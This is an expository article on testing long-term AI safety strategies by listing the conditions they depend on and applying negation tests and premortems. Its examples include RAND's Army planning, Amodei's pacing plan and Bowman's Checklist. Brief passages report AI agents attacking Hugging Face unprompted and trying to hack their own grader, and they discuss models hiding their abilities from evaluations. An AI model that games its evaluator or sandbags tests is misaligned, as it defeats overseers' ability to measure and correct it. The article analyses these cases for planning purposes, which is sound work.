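# Testing a long-term AI strategy by listing the conditions it needs and asking how each could fail

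## What it means for a plan to depend on conditions

A strategy, or plan, is a set of actions meant to bring about a stated outcome, together with the reasons for expecting that outcome. AI companies, governments and independent researchers have published strategies for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI. Each works only if certain things about the world turn out to be true. An analyst can test a strategy by listing these conditions, looking for ways each could fail, judging how likely it is that all of them hold, and then changing the plan where it is weakest. The procedure isn't specific to AI, and it is easiest to follow with a small example.

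### A dinner for two

James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) uses the example of someone who plans a quiet Friday dinner for two on the patio of a nice restaurant. Both people must be free, a patio table must be available, the weather must be warm and dry, the traffic must be tolerable, and the diner must have enough money. Each of these is a condition, a statement about the world whose truth or falsity affects whether the plan succeeds. An assumption is the planner's belief, stated or unstated, that a condition holds or will hold. Unstated assumptions do the most damage. Dewar's diner may take it for granted that the guest will enjoy a seafood menu, and if the guest is allergic, the evening is ruined even though the other conditions held.

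A failure mode is a specific way a condition could turn out false or a safeguard could stop working. The condition that the car gets the diner to the restaurant has at least two failure modes: the car may not start at home, or it may break down on the road. Dewar treats them separately because they call for different remedies. The diner could use a neighbour's car if their own doesn't start, or call an auto club if it breaks down on the road.

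If a necessary condition doesn't hold, the plan as written fails, while a helpful condition only raises the plan's chances. The guest being free on Friday is necessary, but light traffic is only helpful, since the couple can arrive ten minutes late and still eat. Whether a condition is necessary depends on exactly what the plan is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door, where using the key is necessary only for opening it in the normal way, without violence. Similarly, fine weather is necessary for dinner on the patio but only helpful if dinner can move indoors. An analyst therefore has to specify the plan and its intended outcome before calling any condition necessary, and some disagreements over whether a condition is necessary are about what the plan was for.

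A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome by itself, and no single condition of the dinner does that. All of them together would if the list were complete, but Dewar warns that no planner can list everything. The kitchen crew may go on strike, a mudslide may intervene, or, in an extreme case, a meteorite may hit. So an analyst who finds one false necessary condition has shown that the plan fails as written, but finding every listed condition true doesn't guarantee success, because an unlisted one could still fail.

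Logic textbooks commonly count B as necessary for A whenever "if A, then B" is true, which is too loose for planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses the sentence "If John wins the race, we will celebrate." On the textbook reading, the celebration is a necessary condition of the victory, but arranging a celebration would not help John win. A plan's conditions should be things that success depends on, not things that merely follow from it. What follows from success can still serve as evidence, because if nobody is celebrating, John probably lost.

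### A three-step plan for AI

Four terms recur in AI strategies. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, although *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses the objection that intelligence may not be a single quantity by which people and machines can be ranked. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions, and also the state in which they do. Existential risk, in the same paper, is the risk that humanity dies out, shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices about its own future. This definition excludes the milder case in which AI systems hold political control but people keep much of their private freedom.

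In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In the step he calls embedded evaluators, each leading company would give outside inspectors ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In democratic coordination, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In global coordination, the United States and other democracies would seek terms with authoritarian governments.

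Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, but for inspection to cover the whole industry, its rivals must also let evaluators in, and the evaluators must be free to publish unflattering findings. Democratic coordination depends on the US government, which would have to grant an antitrust exemption before competitors could talk, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Global coordination requires the Chinese government to want a deal and a way for each side to check that the other is complying. The whole plan also depends on how companies use the time it gains. Amodei expects much lower risk if slowing down buys an extra year or two and researchers use it to advance alignment. If companies spent that time on new products instead, they could complete every step without achieving that reduction in risk.

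Several of these conditions looked doubtful at first. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the idea as an attempt to curb China's AI development. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, could cite evaluators working with Anthropic, a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry, and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. None of these measures limits how fast anyone develops AI, but they show that a judgement about a condition can become outdated within two months.

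Amodei says that the steps in his plan need not come strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others, so whether the plan fails without global coordination depends on which outcome it is meant to achieve. American companies could develop AI more slowly and with better inspection without an agreement with China, but slowing the frontier everywhere would require one. Embedded evaluators are harder to do without, because Amodei relies on them to verify any commitment about pace.

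### When every condition is needed, and when any one will do

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Michael Dickens, 2026) describes two ways a plan can depend on conditions. If a plan has three steps that work only under conditions A, B and C respectively, it has AND dependence, and it succeeds only if all three conditions are true. A plan has OR dependence if it combines three actions, X, Y and Z, that work under A, B and C respectively, regardless of whether the other conditions hold. This plan fails only if all three conditions are false.

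Three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations. A plan that needs all three to be true succeeds in one of those combinations, while a plan that needs at least one succeeds in seven. The combinations are seldom equally likely, so these counts don't give the odds of success. Estimating those odds requires multiplying probabilities with some care.

Turning from success to failure swaps the two words:

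- If success requires A and B and C, then failure requires only not-A or not-B or not-C.
- If success requires only A or B or C, then failure requires not-A and not-B and not-C.

A backup therefore turns a necessary condition into a helpful one. If the diner can reach the restaurant only in his own car, that car has to run. Once his neighbour agrees to lend him hers, the plan depends on a weaker condition, that at least one of the two cars runs.

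Cappelen and colleagues apply OR dependence to the survival of humanity, describing four routes, any one of which is enough. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals. They add that humanity's prospects depend on how reliable each route is and on whether the routes would fail independently of one another.

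Each route also has AND dependence, meaning that several conditions must all hold. A ban, for example, needs the whole world to agree, even though every party has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI, and it then needs enforcement. A strategy with several alternatives can therefore be much weaker than their number suggests if each alternative has many requirements.

### What sets long-term AI strategies apart

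When an everyday plan fails because one of its conditions was false, people can usually try again. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people will have to align a dangerous AI system on the "first critical try". He would not call any of the difficulties he lists impossible if researchers had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as they usually do in science. If he is right about the single try, planners have to find any false condition beforehand, because they won't be able to correct it after the plan fails.

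Researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn beforehand. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers the case in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and each generation builds a more capable one. It calls managing that process a "wicked problem" because nobody can fully define the requirements, every attempted solution changes the problem, and there is no clear way to test the safeguards fully before using them. *The Three Filters* (2026) is by Alex Amadori, who works for ControlAI, a group that favours international coordination to stop or slow progress toward superintelligence. It argues that companies find and repair failures on common tasks where mistakes show up quickly, then have to hope the resulting safety carries over to new tasks, such as AI research itself.

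Amodei is more hopeful. He says that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but that current models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong. His view gets some support from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. The attack did little economic damage, and researchers can learn from it, though more about the kinds of failure to expect than about whether a repair will hold in a far more capable system. Any plan to learn from present models therefore depends on the condition that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

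A plan's conditions can also fail because rival states and companies respond to the plan. Amadori expects a government that fears losing the race to superintelligence to turn to theft, sabotage and finally open war, and he expects a company's own government to seize its project before completion. He argues from incentives and is more confident than his evidence justifies. The analysis needs only the weaker claim that a condition such as "our lead will last" becomes harder to maintain once rivals know how much depends on it. AI systems can adapt as well. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance, so a planner who relied on that grade would have depended on something the agents were trying to corrupt.

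Conditions also differ in how long they must hold. The dinner needs good weather for one evening. Dewar describes a manufacturer that responds to a cheaper competitor by refitting its factories in a novel way. The refit stretches its finances, so the company now needs stable interest rates for three years. Its original survey of outside threats did not include that condition, because the plan itself created it. An agreement to slow AI has to hold every day of its term, through elections and changes of leadership at the companies. A permanent ban has to hold even longer, and Cappelen and colleagues set the time frame for their survival stories at a few thousand years.

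A strategy may help cause the problems its planners fear, so an AI strategist who estimates the chance that a condition holds has to ask whether the strategy is changing that chance. Anthropic's strategy includes what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices put pressure on its competitors to match them. He concedes in his November essay that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that such a company draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for better practices, which is a bad trade-off if even the best practices on offer are inadequate. Writing about AI may also affect how it behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in training data can be self-fulfilling, with accounts of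 misbehaving systems encouraging misbehaviour and accounts of well-behaved ones encouraging good behaviour.

### Forecasts, scenarios and risk lists

Forecasts, scenarios and risk lists resemble this analysis and often supply material for it. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, as when Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A scenario describes one possible course of events, and a risk list names dangers, as Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* does. All three can be written without any plan in mind, whereas someone analyzing conditions starts from a particular plan and works out what it needs. How much a forecast matters then depends on the plan, just as a forecast of rain matters far more to a dinner on the patio than to one indoors.

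Listing a plan's conditions overlaps with writing scenarios and listing dangers. Dewar finds that scenarios from outside consultants are often hard to relate to an organisation's actual planning, and he generates his own by supposing that one of the plan's assumptions has failed. Amadori starts with three dangers (war between nuclear powers, misaligned AI that kills everyone, and a permanent dictatorship) and tests plans by requiring them to avoid all three.

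The method grew out of largely separate fields. Dewar and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning in a military setting. His book opens with American officers in 1940 who dismiss a colleague's suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air. In the early 1960s, reliability engineers at Bell Laboratories drew fault trees for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, using the same AND and OR to trace a failure back to combinations of causes. Psychologists who study decisions contributed the premortem, in which a facilitator tells a group that its plan has failed and asks the members to explain why.

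## How to find the conditions a plan depends on

### Start from the outcome

A plan's necessary conditions depend on its intended outcome, so the list starts with a description of that outcome. AI governance researchers call a description of success and the route to it a theory of victory. Corin Katzke, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, contrasts this with a threat model, which describes a catastrophe and how it comes about. He thinks theories of victory may be the better tool for judging strategies, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many.

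Katzke suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. He spells out only the last, using arithmetic. If a strategy lowers the risk of existential catastrophe to 1% a year and keeps it there, the chance of catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the risk starts at 1% but shrinks by a twentieth every year, the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds about 18%. Katzke therefore prefers theories of victory in which the risk keeps falling, though he accepts that a strategy that only keeps it low may be easier to achieve and could allow time for a better one.

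Katzke also reviews six theories of victory that Hobbhahn and colleagues had proposed. In one, alignment turns out to be much easier than expected. He regards this as more a hope than a plan, and it gives nobody anything to do. In another, a terrible accident that leaves humanity intact provokes strict regulation. A government could draft the regulations in advance, but it wouldn't cause the accident. Governments could act on a third, in which the United States and China set and enforce safety standards.

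"The United States and China cooperate on AI safety" is too vague to list conditions for. It could mean a hotline or a treaty with inspectors, and a treaty needs far more to go right. The analyst has to specify what the two governments will have agreed to, by what date, and what the agreement is supposed to prevent.

### Reading assumptions out of a plan

Assumption-based planning, the RAND method, has five steps. In the first two, planners find a plan's assumptions and pick out the ones that matter. The other three produce signposts for watching an assumption, shaping actions to protect it, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

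Dewar and three RAND colleagues described the method for the US Army in 1993. They count any assertion about the future that underlies a plan as an assumption, however well founded it seems. For example, "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" is an estimate from indirect evidence, but planners who treat it as a fact won't think to check it. In *A taxonomy of assumptions*, part of his later book, Dewar (2002) replaces "assertion" with "judgment or evaluation", which makes it clearer that a person made the judgment and could be wrong.

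The 1993 guide sorts assumptions by whether planners state them and why.

| Kind of assumption | How it arises | Example from Army planning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, directed | A higher authority tells the planners to make it | NATO will still exist in 15 years |
| Explicit, elected | The planners choose it themselves | No major nuclear exchange will occur in the planning period |
| Implicit, unrecognized | The planners don't notice it | The United States will at least match any enemy in long-range weapons |
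| Implicit, suppressed | The planners leave it unsaid | There will still be a separate Army in 15 years |

Few plans connect a belief about the world to the action it justifies, so the analyst has to reconstruct the connection. *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), a blog summary of the book, recommends searching the text for "will" and "must". In a plan to slow AI, "rival companies will admit inspectors" is a prediction, and "Congress must grant an exemption" is something the plan needs other people to do. A sentence that begins "we will" usually describes an action. Dewar and his colleagues work backwards from such sentences, asking what would have to be true of the world for the action to be the right one.

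They find that sentences about choices reveal more about a plan's assumptions than sentences about quality. A promise to produce the best soldiers reveals little, since no army sets out to produce the worst. But an army that promises to stress attack over defence has given something up, presumably because of something it believes about its enemies. Dewar calls separating a plan into actions and assumptions "disassembling" it, and linking each action to the assumptions behind it "rationalizing" it. An action that no stated assumption justifies is a good place to look for an unstated one.

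Planners often dispute an unstated assumption when an analyst points it out, so Dewar and his colleagues recommend building a case from the planning documents. The analyst shows where the plan relies on the assumption and how the plan would suffer if it failed, then notes that the planners never discuss what they would do if that happened. Interviews, speeches, testimony and earlier studies can add to the case.

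Outsiders also help find assumptions. In *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar suggests showing them a list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", since a newcomer may see something too obvious for the planners to have written down. He adds that when a plan succeeds, its assumptions can become so habitual that planners stop noticing them. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on an endless boom. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

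### What RAND found in the Army's plans

The method grew out of the Army 21 project, in which the US Army tried to work out how it should fight up to thirty years in the future. Dewar and his colleagues started with a draft concept from September 1990, which looked about fifteen years ahead. They read the documents, interviewed the officers who had developed the concept, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit.

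An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. The researchers published nine examples, but in retrospect they thought that only the unstated ones arguably qualified. This is weak evidence that unstated assumptions matter more in general, because the same people devised the method, applied it and judged the result. It does show that a planner who checks only the stated assumptions can miss load-bearing ones.

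In the second step, planners also identify which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that plausible events could make them false within the plan's time span. Without a time limit, every assumption would be vulnerable, because almost anything could change eventually. Dewar and his colleagues tell planners to record several ways in which each assumption could fail. For example, the Army had long assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. That assumption could have failed if enemies overran the continent, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, voters at home demanded a withdrawal, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, though few planners would have ranked that as the most likely outcome.

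People who try to imagine the distant future tend to extend the latest news. To prevent this, the researchers asked 16 experts to pretend that they had slept for thirty years and knew only that no major nuclear war had occurred. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out what the Army should now be doing. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible and relevant, because they had no reason to ask about things they took for granted. Over three rounds, which 14 of them completed, the experts saw one another's questions, revised their own, ranked them and explained how each affected the way the Army fights.

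The researchers then matched the questions to the list of assumptions and chose four pairs for closer study. One expert had asked whether a rival military superpower existed, and a "yes" would threaten the assumption that the United States could at least match any enemy's long-range weapons. The researchers admit they had no systematic way to match questions to assumptions. All the experts worked at RAND, and almost half were visiting Army officers, so the exercise probably missed changes that people in other fields would have thought of.

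### The negation test

RAND's way of finding load-bearing assumptions is to suppose that each one is false. A stricter version of the same test identifies necessary conditions:

1. Write down the outcome, the deadline and the actions in the plan.
2. Suppose that the condition is false, and describe one concrete way in which that happens.
3. Keep the actions as they are. Nobody may invent a remedy at this point.
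4. Ask whether those actions could still bring about the outcome. If they couldn't, the condition is necessary. If they could but with a lower chance, it is helpful, and if the chance is the same, the condition can come off the list.
5. Repeat the exercise for other ways in which the condition could be false.

The Army's 1990 concept relied on its long-range weapons being effective. That condition would fail if other countries acquired countermeasures and the weapons stopped hitting their targets. The condition is necessary because the plan had no substitute for the weapons, and Dewar and his colleagues judged that their failure would seriously undermine it. The Army also assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations. If the allies stayed at home in some war, the Army would carry on in the same way with less support, so this condition is only helpful. Yet the researchers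 point out that the Army had spent a great deal of money and effort on preparing to fight with allies, so how much an organisation cares about something is a poor guide to whether its plan depends on it.

The two versions of the test give different results when an assumption fails in a welcome way. If the threat to Europe vanishes, a plan to defend Europe hasn't failed, but the Army needs a new plan. The assumption that the threat will last is therefore load-bearing, but it isn't a necessary condition of success.

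In step 4, the analyst should count only success that the planned actions bring about, not success by luck. A dinner guest who never received the invitation might happen to walk past the restaurant at the right moment, but the invitation was still necessary to the plan.

Soldiers use "necessary" in another sense. *Assumptions a fatal oversight*, in Military Strategy Magazine, quotes a definition in which an assumption is necessary if a commander needs it to finish planning. Such an assumption can be a harmless guess that fills a gap, or it may be one the plan depends on. The article's example is General Tommy Franks's assumption that the Iraqi government would remain in place after the American invasion, which allowed planning to go ahead but was false.

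Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, describe a shorter check from project management. Planners ask first whether an assumption could prove false, and then whether that would affect the project. They are most likely to go wrong on the assumptions they have stopped doubting, and with this order they will set those aside before asking how much depends on them. RAND's method puts importance first, so these assumptions stay on the list longer.

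Iley and Bil also criticise RAND's method for having no explicit step in which planners identify why an assumption might fail, or review it once the plan is under way. The first criticism is only partly fair, since the 1993 guide includes identifying the different ways each assumption could fail. The second is stronger, because planners using the guide carry assumptions over from one planning cycle to the next, which does little to help a plan that goes wrong between cycles.

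### Dividing and wording conditions

Splitting a condition is worthwhile when its parts could fail for different reasons or call for different responses. The Army's list included the assumption that the United States would have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility. A rival could catch up in satellites while its transport aircraft remained far behind, and the Army would respond differently to gains in each area, so the assumption is better treated as three conditions.

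It also makes lists long. Dewar and his colleagues set no limit, though they call 2,000 assumptions clearly too many. They prefer to wait to cut the list until the second step has removed the assumptions that nothing plausible could overturn. If the list is still too long, they rank the remaining assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it fails in time to matter. They want senior leaders involved in the cutting, because a planner who drops an assumption also drops every option for dealing with its failure.

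Long lists of conditions tend to include overlaps. To check a pair, the analyst supposes that the first condition is true and asks whether the second could still be false, then reverses the two. Parity in long-range weapons and the effectiveness of American long-range weapons are both worth keeping, though they sound alike. If every country had good countermeasures, there would be parity but nobody's missiles would work. If a rival built better missiles, parity would be lost but the American ones might still hit their targets. "Inspectors publish what they find inside the company", however, can't be true unless "inspectors have access to the company" is also true. The analyst can keep only the first, or keep both and reword the first as "inspectors who have access publish what they find".

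The wording should also allow evidence to count against a condition. One of the Army's assumptions was that it would continue to play a primary role in maintaining global stability. A workshop on the project tried hard but found no single event that would show this to be false. If United Nations troops went to a conflict instead of American ones, that might be the start of a trend or an exception. Such events were easier to find for long-range weapons, because a rival must demonstrate and field its countermeasures, which others can observe.

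A better version of the first assumption might be that American troops will lead most large international interventions over the next twenty years, which anyone could check by counting the interventions. But this more precise statement could prove false while the plan still worked, for instance if the Army followed another country's lead in most interventions but kept the same tasks. The analyst therefore needs to repeat the negation test after rewording a condition.

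### Turning a checklist into conditions

Many AI strategies are lists of things to do. Sam Bowman, who then led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) as his personal best guess at what Anthropic or a similar company must accomplish for the development of superhuman AI to go well. He divides the work into three periods. In the first, companies prepare for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could replace a person in any remote job. In the second, such systems exist and do much of the safety research. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman. He lists no goals for this period because he hopes the company will already have made its most important decisions.

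A goal such as "protect algorithmic secrets" is a task rather than a claim that can be true or false. It also doesn't show what else has to go right for the task to be worth doing.

Bowman states seven assumptions at the start, but the negation test shows that some of them are reasons for having the plan rather than conditions it depends on. He assumes that alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems grow more powerful. If that is false, his plan succeeds more easily. He also assumes that transformative AI, if possible, will probably arrive this decade. If it comes later, the company has longer to prepare.

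Bowman's descriptions of the three periods contain the conditions without which the plan might fail. He writes that if adequate safeguards for superhuman systems exist, it will probably be because AI sped up safety research during the second period, which he warns may end abruptly. The plan therefore needs that period to last long enough for AI systems to do the research while people can still check it. If the period is too short, the checklist includes no other way to finish the work. He acknowledges that he is also counting on danger and capability to rise together fairly predictably.

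Some of his goals correspond to conditions that would help the plan but aren't essential. He wants interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to provide strong evidence of safety, but if it falls short he expects to rely on stress tests and other research. The plan does depend on his goal for alignment. By the end of the second period, he wants companies to have completely solved its core problems, or to have achieved a substitute that is almost as hard and still rules out a catastrophic loss of control. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic judged it unlikely that they would understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they would know if they had. Writing this goal as a condition, instead of as a task on a checklist, shows that the plan depends on something that people at the company concerned don't expect to happen.

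One item will show how the conversion works. Bowman wants Anthropic to build well-calibrated evaluations for ASL-4 and ASL-5. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale of the protection that a model requires. In his account, the fourth level covers models with nearly human autonomy or a plausible potential for catastrophic misuse, and the fifth covers broadly superhuman ones. The ASL-4 half of the goal contains at least four conditions:

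- Before Anthropic has a model that requires ASL-4 protection, it has a test that would identify such a model if the model did its best.
- A model that recognises the test cannot hide its abilities.
- Outside experts who see the results agree that the model, and others like it, require the protection.
- Anthropic puts the protection in place when the test calls for it.

Without the phrase "if the model did its best", the first condition would already include the second, since a test doesn't identify a dangerous model that can pass it by deception. It helps to separate them because a badly designed test and a deceptive model need different fixes. Each condition can also be shown to be false. The first is false, for example, if a model passes as harmless and users later get it to do something that the test should have caught in a cooperative model.

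The third condition is necessary only if the plan aims for the whole industry to handle its models safely, because other companies and governments would then have to be convinced. If the aim is only for Anthropic to handle its own models safely, the company can add the protection without anyone's agreement.

### Conditions on the planner's own conduct

The fourth condition is about Anthropic itself, so RAND's method would probably have left it out. In the Army study, Dewar and his colleagues focused on aspects of the world that the Army could barely influence, and set aside assumptions about how the Army would behave. They wanted to separate the question of whether the Army had understood its surroundings from whether it had chosen the right response. Iley and Bil also consider the restriction practical because it shortens the list.

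Leaving an AI company's own decisions off the list of conditions is risky, because its plan may depend on its giving up money or a lead over its rivals. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy relied on the company being able to pause if it couldn't make its models safe. Bowman listed preparing for a pause as one of his goals and warned that in the worst cases a pause could threaten the company's survival. He also wrote that staying close to the frontier of AI development was perhaps its top priority in the first period, subject to the safety rules. An analyst should therefore list "Anthropic will pause when its policy requires it" as a condition and consider what could prevent it, such as a shortage of cash or a rival about to overtake the company.

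Conditions that concern the planners' own intentions are easy to miss, because planners write "we will" and take those intentions for granted. Replacing "we" with the organisation's name helps, since people are readier to doubt a company than themselves. Bowman goes further with the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for dismissing fears of catastrophe. He imagines that another company adopts Anthropic's policy and puts someone in charge who thinks most concerns about the safety of very capable AI are nonsense. A well-written policy should still keep that company safe, or at least make any failure obvious to everyone. If it would do neither, the policy depends on the goodwill of the people who apply it, and that goodwill belongs on the list of conditions.

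Bowman finds it hard to see how Anthropic's policy could pass unless the company commits to accepting the decisions of outside organisations. These organisations would do more than Amodei's embedded evaluators, who don't decide whether a company may release a model. Bowman adds that Anthropic can do little to create them, because they must be free of conflicts of interest with the companies they judge. So a company that wants its plan to stop depending on its own good behaviour needs someone else to set up a competent and widely trusted judge.

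## The premortem and the evidence for it

The negation test requires an analyst to describe a concrete way a condition could be false. People who believe in a plan find this hard, and they may prefer not to try in a meeting with the people who wrote it. The American psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem to deal with both problems. In a premortem, people are told that the plan has already failed and are asked to explain why.

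### Klein's procedure

The US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout for its staff, takes the steps from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*:

1. People who already know the plan meet for about an hour, each with a few sheets of paper.
2. The facilitator pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has ended in a total, embarrassing disaster. The ball doesn't show the cause.
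3. Each person spends three minutes writing down every reason they can think of.
4. Going round the room, each person reads out one reason at a time until nobody has any left, and the facilitator writes them all on a whiteboard.
5. The group deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the group takes out the list and checks whether any of the problems is starting to appear.

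Klein described much the same steps in a 2007 article for the *Harvard Business Review*. Collins writes in *The premortem* that, in this version, participants write down even the reasons they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or office politics, and the project manager reads out the first reason.

A premortem can take an hour longer than asking "What could go wrong?", but Klein argues that people who hear that question still assume the plan will work and unknowingly limit what they look for. In a premortem, they treat failure as certain, so they don't have to decide whether it is likely enough to mention. They also write down their reasons before anyone speaks, so the first speaker can't set the direction for the others, and people with different experience can give different reasons.

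Criticising a plan in front of the people who wrote it can look disloyal. In a premortem everyone has to explain the imagined failure, so people impress colleagues by finding a good explanation. McDermott (2023) recalls that when she was just out of college, she felt pressure to say something insightful in a project meeting that Klein led, to show that she belonged there, and that the exercise got everyone talking. Brookings' *The art and science of pre-mortems* also recommends the method to counter social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of.

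Klein gives the example of a military project to write algorithms for officers planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on field laptops. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

Dissent may be less safe outside the meeting. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems on American national security plans, warn that the results could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken a plan until it carries little risk and little benefit. They therefore run premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and keep no written record. This protects the participants, but nobody can review the list three months later. An AI company would also have to choose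 whether to keep a record, since journalists, regulators and rivals would be interested in a list of ways its safety plan could fail.

### One condition or the whole plan

Klein designed the premortem for whole projects, but an analyst who has listed a plan's conditions can also run it on a single condition. Amodei's plan to slow AI development, for example, needs outside evaluators who are free to publish unflattering findings. The facilitator might say, "It is 2035. The evaluators still have access to the companies, but they have published no unflattering findings for years. Why?"

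Participants might answer that the evaluators hoped for jobs at the companies, that governments classified the findings because they described ways to attack computer networks, or that company lawyers held up each report until the model was obsolete. These failures need different remedies, since a rule against taking jobs at the companies would not stop governments from classifying findings. The facilitator specifies that the evaluators still have access. Otherwise, much of the group would explain how the companies shut them out, which is a failure of a different condition.

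If the facilitator says instead, "It is 2035, and slowing down did nothing to reduce the risk," the answers will range more widely. One person may write that China never joined, and another that the companies spent the extra time on new products. Few are likely to name a cause as specific as the evaluators' job prospects. But the broad question can bring up conditions that nobody had listed. People who see a list of possible causes tend to overlook what is missing from it, as an experiment with fault trees showed, so it makes sense to ask the broad question before showing anyone the list. Later, the facilitator can look for gaps directly by saying that every listed condition held and the plan failed anyway.

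The narrow version is most useful for conditions that everyone trusts, because people explaining why a whole plan failed will blame the parts they already doubt. RAND's experts imagined waking after thirty years, but nobody told them that anything had failed, so they could leave out whatever they took for granted.

A premortem doesn't show that failure is likely, because the facilitator declares the failure and a group can explain how almost any condition failed. People tend to think a past event was likely if they can easily explain it, which is one source of hindsight bias. A vivid account of an imagined failure could mislead them in the same way, so the analyst should estimate the probability of failure separately.

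### More reasons or better reasons

In psychology, prospective hindsight means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. In an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. In a passage quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, they wrote only that looking back from the future "might improve decision-making".

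This was the only research Klein cited in 2007, and Collins points out that he changed the result. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the researchers only counted the reasons participants gave. To support Klein's claim, they would have had to wait for an outcome, establish what caused it, and count how many of the reasons matched. The three extra reasons might include the true cause, or they might be variations on the other ten.

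A longer list is still useful to an analyst, because overlooking a failure mode can ruin a plan, while checking an unnecessary one only takes time. But Klein was wrong to present the 30% as a gain in accuracy.

An experiment with engineers came closer to testing whether the reasons are correct. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming. A black swan here is a potentially catastrophic event that is very hard to predict. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six, each taught one of the two techniques. The teams had 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks.

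A panel of senior faculty members judged the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the black swans that had surprised the original planners. This is good evidence that a premortem can improve the quality of the reasons people give as well as their number. However, 101 people would make only 17 to 25 teams of that size, and all of them worked on the same torpedo. Gallop reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, so it presumably didn't do better on every measure.

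### Confidence and performance

Most experiments have measured confidence instead. In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as either list did.

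Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident. Suppose a plan has a 40% chance of success. Someone who lowers their estimate from 80% to 60% after a premortem becomes more accurate, but someone who lowers it from 40% to 20% becomes less accurate. Veinott and her colleagues couldn't tell which had happened, because nobody carried out the plan. The students then proposed solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem. That rise was justified only if the solutions would have worked, and nobody tested them. A company could reassure itself in the same way by writing a remedy next to each failure mode without testing any of them.

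*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, later compared imagining failure with imagining success. The researchers showed 53 students an email telling them to change their passwords within five days because of a possible security breach, and asked how confident they were that the plan would succeed. Only the students who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than a control group that did an unrelated task. Confidence therefore seems to fall because people imagine failure, not just because they imagine the future. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did it in groups. An analyst without a team can therefore use the method, although such a small experiment could easily miss a modest advantage for groups.

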